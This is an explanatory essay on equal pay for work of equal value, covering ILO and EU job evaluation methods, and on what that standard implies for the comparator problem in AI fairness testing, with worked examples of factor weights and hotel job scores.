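# Equal Work, Work of Equal Value, and Comparability in AI Fairness Metrics

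## Equal work, work of equal value, and what AI fairness tests compare

"Equal pay for equal work" and "equal pay for work of equal value" are two legal standards for judging whether a difference in pay between women and men is discriminatory. The first lets a woman compare her pay with that of a man who does the same or virtually the same job in equivalent conditions. The second also lets her compare it with that of a man whose job is quite different, provided the two jobs have the same overall value on objective factors such as skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions. The person or job used for comparison is called the comparator.

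Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for fairness also have to decide whether two people are alike enough to compare before they can object that a system gave them unequal outputs. Many of their tests resemble the equal-work standard, because the tester gives a system two inputs that are identical except for a name or pronoun. It is an open question whether anything like the equal-value standard could work for AI by identifying different cases that deserve comparable outputs.

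### The 1951 Convention

The main international source of the equal-value standard is the *Equal Remuneration Convention, 1951 (No. 100)*, a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. It came into force in May 1953, and countries are still joining it. Brunei ratified it in October 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

Article 1 defines remuneration as the ordinary wage or salary and anything else the employer gives the worker because of the job, directly or indirectly, in cash or in kind, such as free lodging. It defines equal remuneration for work of equal value as "rates of remuneration established without discrimination based on sex". The article does not explain what gives a job its value.

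Article 3 partly fills that gap. It requires states to promote "objective appraisal of jobs on the basis of the work to be ..." where this would help put the principle into effect. The authorities that set wages choose the appraisal method, or employers and unions do where they bargain over wages. The article also permits unequal pay if the difference in rates reflects a difference in the work, as found by an objective appraisal made without regard to sex.

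The ILO adopted Recommendation No. 90 alongside the Convention as non-binding guidance. Its fifth paragraph encourages states to establish methods of appraising jobs, "by job analysis or by other procedures", so that jobs can be classified without regard to sex. Its sixth covers vocational training, welfare services for workers with families, and equal access to occupations. The drafters wanted states to raise women's pay both by revaluing the jobs women already held and by opening other jobs to them.

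Neither text lists any factors. The four familiar factors came from later practice, and the OECD's *Pay transparency in progress*, a survey of its 38 mostly wealthy member countries, describes them as the typical criteria. Fifteen of the 38 now require private employers to carry out gender-neutral job evaluations, which score jobs on such factors.

### Why a same-job rule is too narrow

The ILO's 2013 introductory guide to equal pay illustrates work of equal value with pairs of very different jobs. It compares school meal supervisors, who are mostly women, with park supervisors, who are mostly men, and librarians with refuse collectors. A librarian's work requires more formal knowledge, while a refuse collector's requires more physical effort in worse conditions, but an evaluator who scores both jobs may still give them the same total. Equal work is the special case in which the jobs already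 match, so no scoring is needed. *Promoting Equal Pay*, from the ILO's training centre, describes equal value as the broader concept, which includes cases where men and women do different work.

The wider standard exists because women and men often hold different jobs. Suppose a town council employs forty school meal supervisors, all women, at 12 pounds an hour, and fifteen park supervisors, all men, at 15 pounds. Under a same-job rule, a meal supervisor may compare her pay only with that of other meal supervisors, who are all women on 12 pounds. The council complies, and would still comply if it cut their rate to 10 pounds, because no man does the job. Under the equal-value rule, she can compare her pay with the park supervisors', and if the two jobs score the same, the council has to justify the 3-pound difference.

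It is harder to say how much of the pay gap arises this way. Women in the EU earned on average 11.1% less per hour than men in 2024, before tax, according to *International Equal Pay Day* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The ILO estimates the worldwide gap at about 18%, only two percentage points narrower than in 2018, as Tilo (2026) reported in *'Not enough': Global gender pay gap narrows just 2 points since 2018*. These averages can't be used to count breaches because they mix unequal rates for equivalent jobs with differences in seniority, sector and occupation. The ILO's proposed remedies include objective, gender-neutral job evaluation, along with pay transparency, collective bargaining and investment in care.

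### Cases, outputs and group markers

An AI fairness test examines a system that takes in a case and returns an output. The case may be a person, a loan application, a résumé or a question typed into a chatbot. The output may be a decision, a score or a paragraph of advice. The tester also needs a group marker, which is a feature of the case that signals membership of a group, such as a first name, a pronoun or a ticked box for sex.

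In an identical-input test, the tester takes one case, changes only the group marker and compares the two outputs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to pay. The researchers gave several language models, all of them now old, the same résumés under different names and pronouns, and most of the models proposed lower salaries for women. The tester always has a comparator in such a test, because the tester creates one. A chief executive's résumé draws a very different salary range from an entry-level one, so the researchers standardized the figures before pooling them. This is sensible for isolating the effect of a name, but it means that the test cannot detect whether the models set salaries too low for a whole line of work that mostly women do, which is the meal supervisors' complaint.

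Other tests leave the cases as they are and compare the share of each group's cases that receive a given output. If an employer's software shortlists 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and their ratio is 0.75. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the use of this ratio to the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Demographic parity requires the rates to be equal. It involves no judgement about which individual cases are alike, so it is easy to apply but also easy to satisfy for bad reasons. For example, a lender could approve half the applicants in each of two groups while demanding a higher income from one group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes more generally that demographic parity can hold even when a system treats the groups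 differently.

A third family of tests falls between these two. The tester compares group rates only among cases that share some relevant fact, such as applicants who later repaid their loans. The result depends on which fact the tester treats as relevant.

### Two questions inside "similarly situated outputs"

In an analogy between equal pay and AI fairness, the job corresponds to the case, pay to the output, and the worker's sex to the group marker. The analogy is less exact in one respect, because an evaluator can appraise a librarian's post without knowing who holds it, but the case in a hiring or lending system is usually a person, and group membership may have shaped that person's history.

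Lawyers call two people "similarly situated" when they are alike in the respects that matter for a decision, so treating them differently needs a justification. Calling AI outputs "similarly situated" confuses two questions that have separate answers.

One question is which cases are comparable. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that a demand to treat two people equally has no content until someone specifies what makes them similar in a morally relevant way. The answer also depends on the task. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) borrows an example in which two people are equals when they buy a croissant and unequals when they pay tax. EU judges have had to decide whether full-time workers are comparable with part-time workers, and whether an education from outside the EU is comparable with one from inside it, as Wachter,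 Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) note in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. The rule behind those rulings forbids treating comparable situations differently, or different situations identically, without an objective justification. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) contains a more pessimistic view. An AI system may sort people by combinations of features that match no recognizable group, and then there may be no coherent set of better-treated people to serve as comparators. This objection is stronger against systems that build their own categories than against a complaint that a system disadvantages women, where the groups are known from the start and the difficulty is matching cases across them.

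The other question is when two different outputs are equally good. Equal pay law can mostly avoid it because wages are paid in money and amounts of money are easy to compare, although courts have had to deal with it for payments in kind. Loan decisions and risk scores are nearly as easy to compare, but free text is harder. If two people describe similar disputes with a landlord to a chatbot, one might get three blunt sentences and a telephone number while the other gets a page of careful explanation. The replies differ, but deciding whether either person got less requires a further standard. Job evaluation, which offers a model for the first question, has no method for answering this one.

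### Pay criteria and machine-learning criteria

The closest anyone has come to joining the two fields is a short workshop paper from Google, *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020). It examines what crowdworkers, who label data for AI systems online for small payments, would regard as a fair bonus. It also matches three criteria of fair pay with three criteria from machine learning. In the paper's notation, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, and Ŷ is the system's prediction of it. Pay corresponds to the prediction Ŷ and labour to the true outcome Y.

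| Pay criterion | Machine-learning criterion | Meaning for pay |
|---|---|---|
| Group ⊥ Pay | Demographic parity: Group ⊥ Ŷ | Pay has the same distribution in every group |
| Group ⊥ Pay, given labour | Equal opportunity: Group ⊥ Ŷ, given Y | Among people who do the same labour, pay does not depend on group |
| Group ⊥ labour, given Pay | Sufficiency: Group ⊥ Y, given Ŷ | Among people on the same pay, labour does not depend on group |

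The second row corresponds to the complaint "I earn less than someone who does the same work", and the third row to "I do more work than someone who earns the same". The second row is mislabeled "equal opportunity". Its condition covers everyone and is usually called equalized odds, whereas equal opportunity, in the standard usage that *Counterfactual Bias Testing* follows, covers only people whose true outcome is positive.

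Peng and colleagues carry over a well-known impossibility result. They show that the second and third rows cannot both hold if an employer sets pay from measured outputs, the measurements are an imperfect guide to labour, and the groups differ in how labour or pay is distributed. Their proof cites an earlier theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan about risk scores, but the core of the argument is short. If the second row holds, pay is unrelated to group among people who do the same labour. If the third holds, labour is unrelated to group among people who get the same pay. Provided every combination of pay and labour occurs, both can be true only if neither pay nor labour is related to group at all, which contradicts the assumption that the groups differ.

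In an invented example of the conflict, 60 of 100 workers in group A do demanding work, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. Pay is equally imperfect in both groups: a worker who does demanding work has an 80% chance of the high rate, and anyone else has a 20% chance. The second row therefore holds exactly. In group A, 56 people get the high rate, and 48 of them (86%) did demanding work. In group B, 38 people get it, and 24 of them (63%) did demanding work. People who do the same work have the same chance of the high rate in both groups, but those who get it are less likely to have done demanding work in group B.

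The same split drove a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict reoffending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, both sides could appeal to the maxim "treat like cases alike". The tool's defenders counted people with the same score as like cases, and those people were equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. Its critics compared people who had not gone on to reoffend, among whom the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria, however long, can certify a model as fair, because two groups can pass every item and still differ in some respect that the list leaves out.

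Peng and colleagues cite Richard Darlington, who studied university admissions and observed in 1971 that the more accurately output is measured, the closer one can get to satisfying both conditions. Darlington also suggested polling people about which trade-off they would accept, and the paper by Peng and colleagues is mainly a design for such a poll. They planned to have 1,000 workers transcribe handwriting for an hour and then vote on bonus schemes, half of them with real money at stake. The paper reports no results from the vote, and it is careful not to claim that fairness concerns can simply be "ported" from one domain to another.

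The warning applies especially to job evaluation, because the paper contains none. All the workers in the design do the same transcription task, and "labour" means how much they do and how well. Extending the design to work of equal value would mean replacing labour with a score for the worth of different jobs, so that the second row became "pay does not depend on group, given job value". This extension is an illustration and does not appear in the paper. Its weakness is that no later event reveals the true value of a librarian's job, whereas a lender eventually finds out who repaid.

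No later publication appears to take this step for AI outputs, though several come near it. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) deals with AI that awards pay rises. One of its suggestions is to compare an example employee, Sue, with colleagues who took parental leave of similar length instead of with all the men. This comparison stays within one workplace and matches employees on a single feature. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), members of the public wrote their own fairness criteria for a credit model, and some used several features at once. One participant wanted foreign and non-foreign workers to have the same chance of a "good credit" label, but only among people whose credit was actually bad and whose loan ran for a year or less. People must match on both conditions, so a strength on one cannot make up for a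 weakness on the other, whereas it can when a librarian's work is compared with a refuse collector's.

In their work on machine-supported recruitment, Sahlgren and Laitinen question whether candidates can always be compared in the way fairness tests require. The usual assumption is that, of any two comparable candidates, either one is better or they are equal. But when candidates differ on several dimensions with no common measure, it may be that neither is better and they are not equal either. A fairness test that depends on the distance between them then has no reliable basis. Employers who evaluate jobs face the same difficulty when they weigh knowledge against physical effort, and they handle it by agreeing on a points scale.

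## How job evaluation scores different jobs on one scale

An employer who wants to place a librarian and a refuse collector on one points scale has to break both jobs into the same set of demands and rate each demand separately. Specialists call this analytical job evaluation. *EU-wide guidelines on gender-neutral job evaluation and classification*, a free toolkit published in March 2026 by the European Commission and the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), explains the method in detail. The toolkit is voluntary, and using it does not prove that an employer complies with equal pay law. It includes a case study of an invented catering and events company, Saveur Européenne, which has 275 workers in 21 jobs.

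### Ranking whole jobs and scoring their parts

The older and simpler approach is to judge each job as a whole. Evaluators may rank all the jobs from most to least valuable, sort them into predefined classes, or compare a new job with a familiar one. For firms of 10 to 250 workers with fairly few jobs, the toolkit includes a version called pair comparison. Evaluators compare every pair of jobs, give one point to the more demanding job in each pair, and add up each job's points.

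An evaluator who judges nine jobs consistently will give them nine different scores, from 8 down to 0. No two jobs therefore have equal value until the employer groups them into grades, for example by putting the jobs with 7 or 8 points in the top grade. The scores also don't measure how much more demanding one job is than another. The job with 8 points may be slightly more demanding than the job with 7, or far more.

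Evaluators who use pair comparison must record which factor decided each pair. But they have no fixed rule for weighing a strength on one factor against a weakness on another, so the balance can shift from one pair to the next. The point-factor method, which the toolkit recommends for larger organisations, sets that balance in advance. The European Commission and EIGE consider it the most robust protection against gender bias, though they warn that the choice of factors, the points and the weights can still introduce bias.

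### From job profile to agreed levels

Job evaluation begins with a job profile, a summary of what a job involves and requires. At Saveur Européenne, a committee that included a line chef, an event coordinator and a trade union representative sent a questionnaire to all workers and interviewed twelve of them. The committee learned from one interview that a lead event coordinator managed budgets, negotiated with suppliers and supervised staff as well as organizing events. The profile of the sous chef, the head chef's deputy, covers cooking for large events, training three to five assistant chefs, checking stock, lifting up to 20 kg and working in temperatures of up to 30 °C.

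The committee rates the job, not the person who holds it. If someone without a degree could do the job competently, the current holder's degree earns no points. The holder's performance doesn't affect the score either. Rating jobs also keeps the task manageable, because a company with 500 service employees in the same job needs only one evaluation for all of them, as EIGE points out in *Questions and answers from the webinar launching the updated EU-wide guidelines*.

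Evaluators must also ignore what the job currently pays. The employer will later use the score to judge the pay, so basing the score on the pay would be circular. An underpaid job would score low, and its low pay would then look justified. Someone testing an AI system would make the same mistake by using the system's outputs to decide which cases are comparable.

The committee then rates the profile against a factor plan. The toolkit's plan divides the four factors into 14 subfactors, each with its own levels. EIGE's *Key terms explained* describes levels as positions on a scale that measures the intensity, frequency or duration of a demand, among other dimensions. Most subfactors run from level 0, for little or no requirement, to level 5. Knowledge runs to level 8 to match the European Qualifications Framework, which grades qualifications across the EU.

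Each level has a written definition. On problem-solving, level 1 means minor, routine problems with known solutions, level 3 means varied problems that require some research or adapting existing methods, and level 5 means unique problems with no predefined solution. People can interpret these definitions differently, so the committee at Saveur Européenne agreed on examples from its own kitchens before it rated anything. It placed an ingredient running out unexpectedly at level 2 and redesigning a menu at short notice because a major supply has failed at level 4.

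Each member first rates the job privately, with brief reasons. The chair collects the ratings and presents them without names, and the members discuss any subfactor on which they differ. For the kitchen porter's physical effort, four members chose level 3 and one chose level 4. The profile mentioned frequent lifting of up to 20 kg during shifts of eight to ten hours, which fitted the definition of level 4, so the committee adopted the minority view. Some members had argued for the lower rating because such demands were typical of kitchen jobs. That is a poor reason because it compares the porter only with other kitchen staff, while the scale is meant for every job in the company.

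The committee agrees on the level for one subfactor at a time without looking at the running total, because members might otherwise adjust a level to reach the total they expected.

### Weights and the total

A spreadsheet converts the agreed levels into points. A subfactor's weight is the share of the total score it can contribute, and the preset weights allow a maximum of 1,200 points.

| Factor | Weight | Maximum points | Subfactors, with the maximum points for each |
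|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 40% | 480 | Knowledge 144; interpersonal and communication 96; problem-solving 96; planning and organisation 72; physical skills 72 |
| Responsibility | 35% | 420 | People 144; information 96; financial resources 96; goods and equipment 84 |
| Effort | 15% | 180 | Psychosocial and emotional 72; mental 60; physical 48 |
| Working conditions | 10% | 120 | Physical, psychological or emotional environment 84; organisational environment 36 |

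A job's total is the sum, over all the subfactors, of the points attached to the level it received:

V = p₁(ℓ₁) + p₂(ℓ₂) + … + p₁₄(ℓ₁₄)

V is the job's total value, ℓ₁ is its level on the first subfactor, and p₁(ℓ₁) is the points that level earns. The simplest method spaces points evenly across levels, so a job earns the maximum points times its level divided by the top level. Level 3 on interpersonal skills would then be worth 96 × 3/5, or 57.6 points.

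With even spacing, one extra level of responsibility for people is worth 28.8 points and one extra level of physical effort is worth 9.6. Being three levels higher on physical effort therefore offsets being one level lower on responsibility for people. The method is a total-score comparison because the weights set how much of one demand makes up for less of another. EIGE's reason for using a total is that different combinations of demands can be of equal value, and women's jobs should not lose out because their demands fall under different factors.

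It is hard to justify these particular weights over others. The European Commission and EIGE give skills and responsibility the most weight because these are generally fundamental to achieving a job's objectives. They present the weights as illustrative and do not endorse them as a model, but elsewhere in the same toolkit they call them "recommended as a default", which is hard to reconcile with that disclaimer. An employer who doesn't change the weights in the spreadsheet will be using them anyway. An employer who wants different weights needs an objective, gender-neutral reason and should test the new weights on both female-dominated and male-dominated jobs.

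Changing the weights can reverse the order of two jobs even if every rating stays the same. The figure of 1,200 matters much less. EIGE calls it a technical design choice, and doubling all the points would leave the jobs in the same order and proportions.

Some practitioners object to scoring working conditions. At the webinar that launched the toolkit, a participant with 30 years' experience of job evaluation argued that working conditions do not determine the size of a job and that employers should compensate for them through allowances. Others asked why an office-based firm needed the factor at all. EIGE answered that the factor may produce similar scores for every job in such a firm, but that leaving it out risks overlooking night shifts, irregular hours or harassment. Where conditions are uniform, keeping the factor does little harm, because adding the same number of points to every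 job does not change the differences between them. The argument for allowances is more serious, since an employer who pays a supplement for heat and also awards points for it may be paying for it twice.

### A sous chef and an event coordinator

The committee at Saveur Européenne gave the sous chef 480 points and the lead event coordinator 475. The case study gives only these totals, so the levels in the table below are illustrative, chosen to fit the two job descriptions and reproduce the totals with evenly spaced points.

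| Subfactor | Sous chef: level (points) | Lead event coordinator: level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4 (72.0) | 4 (72.0) |
| Interpersonal and communication | 3 (57.6) | 4 (76.8) |
| Problem-solving | 2 (38.4) | 3 (57.6) |
| Planning and organisation | 2 (28.8) | 3 (43.2) |
| Physical skills | 3 (43.2) | 0 (0) |
| Responsibility for people | 2 (57.6) | 2 (57.6) |
| Goods and equipment | 3 (50.4) | 1 (16.8) |
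| Information | 0 (0) | 1 (19.2) |
| Financial resources | 0 (0) | 2 (38.4) |
| Mental effort | 2 (24.0) | 2 (24.0) |
| Psychosocial and emotional effort | 1 (14.4) | 2 (28.8) |
| Physical effort | 3 (28.8) | 1 (9.6) |
| Physical, psychological or emotional environment | 3 (50.4) | 1 (16.8) |
| Organisational environment | 2 (14.4) | 2 (14.4) |
| **Total** | **480.0** | **475.2** |

The two jobs have the same level on only four of the 14 subfactors. The sous chef scores 129.6 points more than the coordinator on physical skills, equipment, physical effort, and kitchen heat and noise. The coordinator scores 124.8 points more on communication, problem-solving, planning, information, money and emotional effort, so the totals differ by only 4.8 points. The jobs would not be comparable under a factor-by-factor method, which requires a match on every factor.

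The remaining gap of about five points is too small to be meaningful. With even spacing, the smallest step in the plan, one level on organisational environment, is worth 7.2 points, so the coordinator could have finished ahead if the committee had settled one close call differently.

### Grades and pay

Employers deal with such small gaps by sorting the totals into grades, which the toolkit also calls job groups. Its spreadsheet divides the scale into ten groups of equal width. Jobs with up to 120 points go into group 1, jobs with 121 to 240 points go into group 2, and so on up to group 10, which begins at 1,081. The employer should then treat all jobs in a group as having equal value, so in practice the legal idea of equal value means being in the same group.

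The case study puts the sous chef and the coordinator in group 5, but by the toolkit's ranges both belong in group 4, which covers 361 to 480 points. The error does not affect the comparison, because the two jobs share a group either way. The sous chef's score is so close to the top of group 4 that one more level on any subfactor would have put the job in a higher group than the coordinator's. Any employer who divides a continuous scale into bands will have borderline cases like this.

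Each grade then has a pay range. Saveur Européenne uses eight grades. The midpoint of the lowest grade is 2,500 euros a month, each midpoint is 1.2 times the one below it, and each range extends 10% either side of its midpoint. In grade 5, the midpoint is 5,184 euros and pay runs from 4,666 to 5,702. The pay of two people whose jobs have equal value can therefore differ by about 1,000 euros a month.

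The job determines the grade. Only then can a worker's experience, competence and performance determine where their pay falls in the range, provided the employer judges them by objective and gender-neutral criteria. If a job that mostly women do pays less than a job of equal value that mostly men do, the employer should raise the lower pay. The European Commission and EIGE reject cutting the higher pay instead. They also tell committees not to revise scores to fit existing salaries, and to check bonuses and allowances separately from basic pay.

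A score has meaning only within the organisation that produced it. Another company may use different weights and read the levels differently, so 480 points there may describe a much less demanding job. One webinar participant asked how a company-level method could help when whole sectors dominated by women are badly paid. It can do little by itself, because an evaluation may find a care company's pay consistent even if almost every job there is underpaid compared with the wider economy. The legal rules about comparators determine whether a worker may compare her job with one at another employer.

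### Article 4 of the Pay Transparency Directive

The 1951 Convention called for objective appraisal of jobs without naming any factors. EU law now names them in Article 4 of the 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/970. The article requires employers to have pay structures that make it possible to tell whether two employees' work is comparable in value. The criteria must be objective and gender-neutral, and employers must agree on them with workers' representatives where there are any.

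Article 4 requires the criteria to include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions and, if appropriate, "any other factors which ...". An employer can therefore score a demand that the four factors miss, but any subfactor it adds must not count something already scored elsewhere. In the toolkit's example, a subfactor for operating heavy machinery would overstate the value of some jobs if the committee already rewarded the same ability under knowledge or physical skills.

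The article adds that "relevant soft skills shall not be undervalued". Soft skills are abilities such as communication, empathy and teamwork, which evaluators have often treated as personality traits. The Directive does not specify how many points would be enough. In the toolkit's plan, interpersonal skills and emotional effort together account for 14% of the maximum score.

Article 4 requires states to make analytical tools available, but it does not oblige employers to use the point-factor method. EIGE confirms that employers may keep an existing system, including a commercial one, as long as it relies on objective and gender-neutral criteria. EIGE does not certify any of these systems.

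The Directive also leaves the weights to employers. Under Recital 26, part of its explanatory preamble, employers should weigh each factor according to its relevance "for the specific job or position concerned". Taken literally, this would undermine the comparison. If an employer gave physical effort a heavy weight when scoring porters and a light one when scoring secretaries, their totals would not be on the same scale. The toolkit avoids the problem by using one set of weights for every job and letting the levels reflect relevance, so a job with no financial responsibility gets level 0 for that factor. One webinar participant asked whether there was a minimum lawful weight that applied whatever the justification, but Article 4 does not set one for any factor.

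A directive takes full effect only when each member state writes it into national law, a step called transposition. Most governments missed the deadline of 7 June 2026. On 18 September, 22 of the 27 states had still not finished, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had transposed the Directive in full, and Belgium, Estonia and Poland in part. Another 13 were working on drafts or had sent them to parliament. Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg had published no text.

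Spain has since issued a royal decree-law to transpose the Directive, published on 18 November and in force from the next day, but the law firm Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) described Spain as still days away from completing transposition. By mid-September, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings over the missed deadline. A week later it began infringement cases against member states over other late directives, on matters from electricity markets to the right to repair, but *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026), in The Brussels Times, did not list pay transparency among them.

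## How bias enters the factors, weights and ratings

An employer can follow the point-factor method exactly and still undervalue the jobs that women mostly do. Assumptions about men's and women's work can affect which demands the plan includes, how many points each can earn and which level the evaluators choose. *Equal value, equal pay* (2025), from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, draws on 16 case studies of the equal-value principle in practice and concludes that analytical methods do not guarantee neutrality. In many of the cases, neutrality was a by-product of a wider pay reform.

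### Demands that earn no points

A job gets no points for a demand that the factor plan leaves out. EIGE's *Building Successful and Inclusive Organisations* lists demands that evaluators often overlook in women's jobs. The list, adapted from ILO and New Zealand government lists, includes calming upset clients, coordinating other people's schedules, lifting adults or children, dealing with death, and handling the corrosive substances in cleaning products. EIGE notes that evaluators can also overlook them in jobs that mostly men do.

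Eurofound warns against both omitting a job demand and counting it twice. Under EIGE's *Factor and subfactor plan*, subfactors must be relevant to the sector, consistently structured and free of gender bias, but no single set suits every job, so the employer still has to judge which ones to include.

Even when a plan includes a demand, its level definitions may leave that demand uncounted in some jobs. *The practical implementation of the work of equal value principle* (Vangeel, van Herreweghe and colleagues, 2025) describes BAS, a Swedish commercial system developed with manufacturing firms in the 1980s. The BAS subfactor for contacts and cooperation counts empathy only at the higher scores, so a care assistant whose job scores lower would get no credit for empathy, however much the work requires.

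The list of jobs can introduce bias before anyone scores them. According to the *Paper on gender bias in the EurOccupations database*, classifications tend to describe women's occupations less specifically than men's. If an employer has six titles for maintenance trades and one for administrative staff, evaluators will score six distinct maintenance jobs but give many different administrative jobs a single average score.

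### Two pairs of hotel jobs in Cyprus

A pilot study in Cypriot hotels, part of a 2014–2016 project, shows how much these choices can matter. Vangeel and colleagues report that researchers adapted a job evaluation tool from the Portuguese restaurant sector and interviewed 80 workers about their jobs. They expected room-maids, all women, to match storekeepers, all men, and housekeepers, all women, to match headwaiters, of whom 17 out of 19 were men. The evaluation plan had 37 subfactors and a maximum of 1,000 points.

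| Factor (maximum points) | Storekeeper | Room-maid | Headwaiter | Housekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills (325) | 177.99 | 169.50 | 285.50 | 270.25 |
| Responsibility (275) | 169.66 | 79.16 | 194.00 | 188.76 |
| Effort (125) | 83.50 | 88.00 | 99.00 | 75.50 |
| Working conditions (275) | 77.75 | 98.25 | 130.25 | 98.25 |
| **Total** | **508.90** | **434.91** | **708.75** | **632.76** |

The researchers treated jobs as equal in value if they fell in the same 30-point class. In both pairs, the men's job was two classes higher, so neither expectation held.

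This plan had subfactors for manual dexterity, physical agility and the ability to work fast, which together gave the room-maid 70 points and the storekeeper 27. A less careful plan without these subfactors would have put the room-maid 117 points behind the storekeeper instead of 74.

Other choices probably lowered her score. The seven effort subfactors cover posture, lifting, interruptions and similar demands, but none covers emotional effort, which has its own subfactor in the EU toolkit. The evaluators also gave her the lowest level for contact with steam, gases or toxic products, the same as the storekeeper. That rating may be right if the hotels used mild cleaning products. The top level would have given her 31.5 more points and moved her up a class. The storekeeper led her by the same amount on the subfactor for purchasing and managing stock.

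The researchers concluded that the scores justified the existing pay gap between headwaiters and housekeepers, but the scores alone don't support that conclusion. The headwaiter's lead of 76 points went with 227 euros more in basic monthly pay, while the storekeeper's lead of 74 points went with only 22 euros more. A higher score may justify some extra pay, but nearly equal leads can't justify a pay gap ten times as large in one pair as in the other. Workers also received shares of a service charge, which widened the first gap and narrowed or reversed the second.

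Scoring mistakes can also hide a pay gap. According to DCI Consulting's *Understanding EU's Toolkit for Job Evaluation Under Pay Transparency Directive*, employers covered by the Directive must report pay gaps within categories of equal-value work from 2027, and gaps of 5% or more require follow-up. If an employer wrongly puts two jobs in different categories, the pay difference between them will not show up as a gap within either category.

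### How much the weights matter

The Cypriot team took its four factor weights from the Portuguese tool, and some members of the advisory committee questioned these weights throughout the project. One researcher therefore recalculated the results twice, first with more balanced factor weights and then with equal points for the subfactors. Vangeel and colleagues report that the totals changed but both pairs remained unequal.

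Published weights vary widely. *Point factor method*, from the job evaluation software company gradar, reproduces a plan that the ILO published in 2009. The table applies the weights from that plan and from the EU toolkit to the hotel scores. In this illustrative calculation, each job keeps the same share of the points available under each factor, and only the factor weights change.

| Weights for skills, responsibility, effort and working conditions | Storekeeper's lead over room-maid | Headwaiter's lead over housekeeper |
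|---|---|---|
| Hotel study: 32.5%, 27.5%, 12.5%, 27.5% | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| ILO plan: 32%, 39%, 19%, 10% | 122.4 | 69.8 |
| EU toolkit: 40%, 35%, 15%, 10% | 112.8 | 65.3 |

The room-maid fares worse under both of the plans that international bodies published to promote gender neutrality. Both give more weight to responsibility, where she scores far below the storekeeper, and less to working conditions, where she scores higher. If skills and effort kept their original weights, her total would match his only if the weight of responsibility fell from 27.5% to about 9% and the difference went to working conditions. Such a plan would be hard to defend on any grounds other than making the two totals equal.

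No set of factor weights could put the housekeeper ahead, because the headwaiter scored higher on all four factors. Someone who thinks that result is wrong has to challenge the subfactors or the ratings.

### Weights fitted to existing wages

Some employers derive weights from their current pay instead of asking a committee to choose them. They record each job's level on every factor and then use regression, a statistical method for fitting an equation to data, to find the weights that best predict what the jobs pay now:

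W = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

W is the job's current wage, x₁ is its level on the first factor and β₁ is the amount by which the wage tends to rise with each extra level. The employer then uses the β values as weights. This is as circular as scoring a job by its current pay, because the weights come from current wages. The method looks objective because nobody has to say how much emotional effort is worth compared with responsibility for equipment.

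Suppose an employer pays 10 euros an hour, plus 2 euros for each level of responsibility for equipment and 50 cents for each level of emotional effort. A job that mostly men do has level 3 on equipment and level 1 on emotional effort, so it pays 16.50 euros. A job that mostly women do has level 1 on equipment and level 3 on emotional effort, so it pays 13.50 euros. The regression will recover weights of 2 and 0.5, predict both wages perfectly and show no underpayment. If the two factors had equal weight, the jobs would have the same score.

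An employer can try to correct for this by fitting the weights only to jobs that mostly men do, or by adding the share of women in each job as a separate term in the equation. The second correction works poorly when almost all the jobs with high emotional demands are women's jobs, because the regression can't separate low pay for emotional effort from low pay for work that women do.

A similar mistake has occurred in health care. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) discusses models that US health systems use to choose patients for extra support. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but used the cost of care as a stand-in. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Past wages are a poor guide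 to a job's value because, like past care costs, they reflect the unequal treatment that the measurement should help to correct.

### Ratings: disagreement and shared error

Evaluators can disagree with one another, and they can also agree on the wrong level. A simple measurement equation separates the two problems:

r = v + b + ε

Here r is the total one evaluator gives a job, v is the correct total, b is an error all evaluators share, and ε is that evaluator's own random error.

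Random error alone can make equal jobs look unequal. Suppose each evaluator's totals vary around the right figure with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 16% of the time, an evaluator who scores two jobs of equal value will put them more than 30 points apart, which is the width of a class in the hotel study. If five evaluators score the jobs independently and average their totals, the chance of a gap that large falls below 1%.

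Averaging does not reduce b. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Repeated measurements with an accurate ruler converge on the true figure, but self-reported heights on dating sites do not, because people exaggerate, men more than women. Similarly, a committee whose members all think cleaning is easy may agree closely on a score that is too low.

There is some evidence that evaluators share such errors. The *Paper on gender bias in the EurOccupations database* cites many studies in which both men and women valued work less when women did it, so a gender-balanced committee may not remove the bias. Tilo (2026), in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*, reports a University of Limerick study in which people paid an AI assistant called Johanna less than one called Johan for identical work. The participants were setting pay, not scoring the demands of a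 job, so the result is only indirect evidence about job evaluation.

A job's current pay may bias evaluators more than the sex of the people who do it. In experiments in the 1980s, Donald Schwab and Robert Grams varied what they told evaluators about a job's pay and the sex of its holders. The stated pay affected the scores, but the stated sex did not. If women's jobs already pay less, evaluators who are influenced by pay will score those jobs lower even if they have no prejudice against women. The EU toolkit requires evaluators to ignore current pay, but this may be hard because people who work in the same company often know what its jobs pay.

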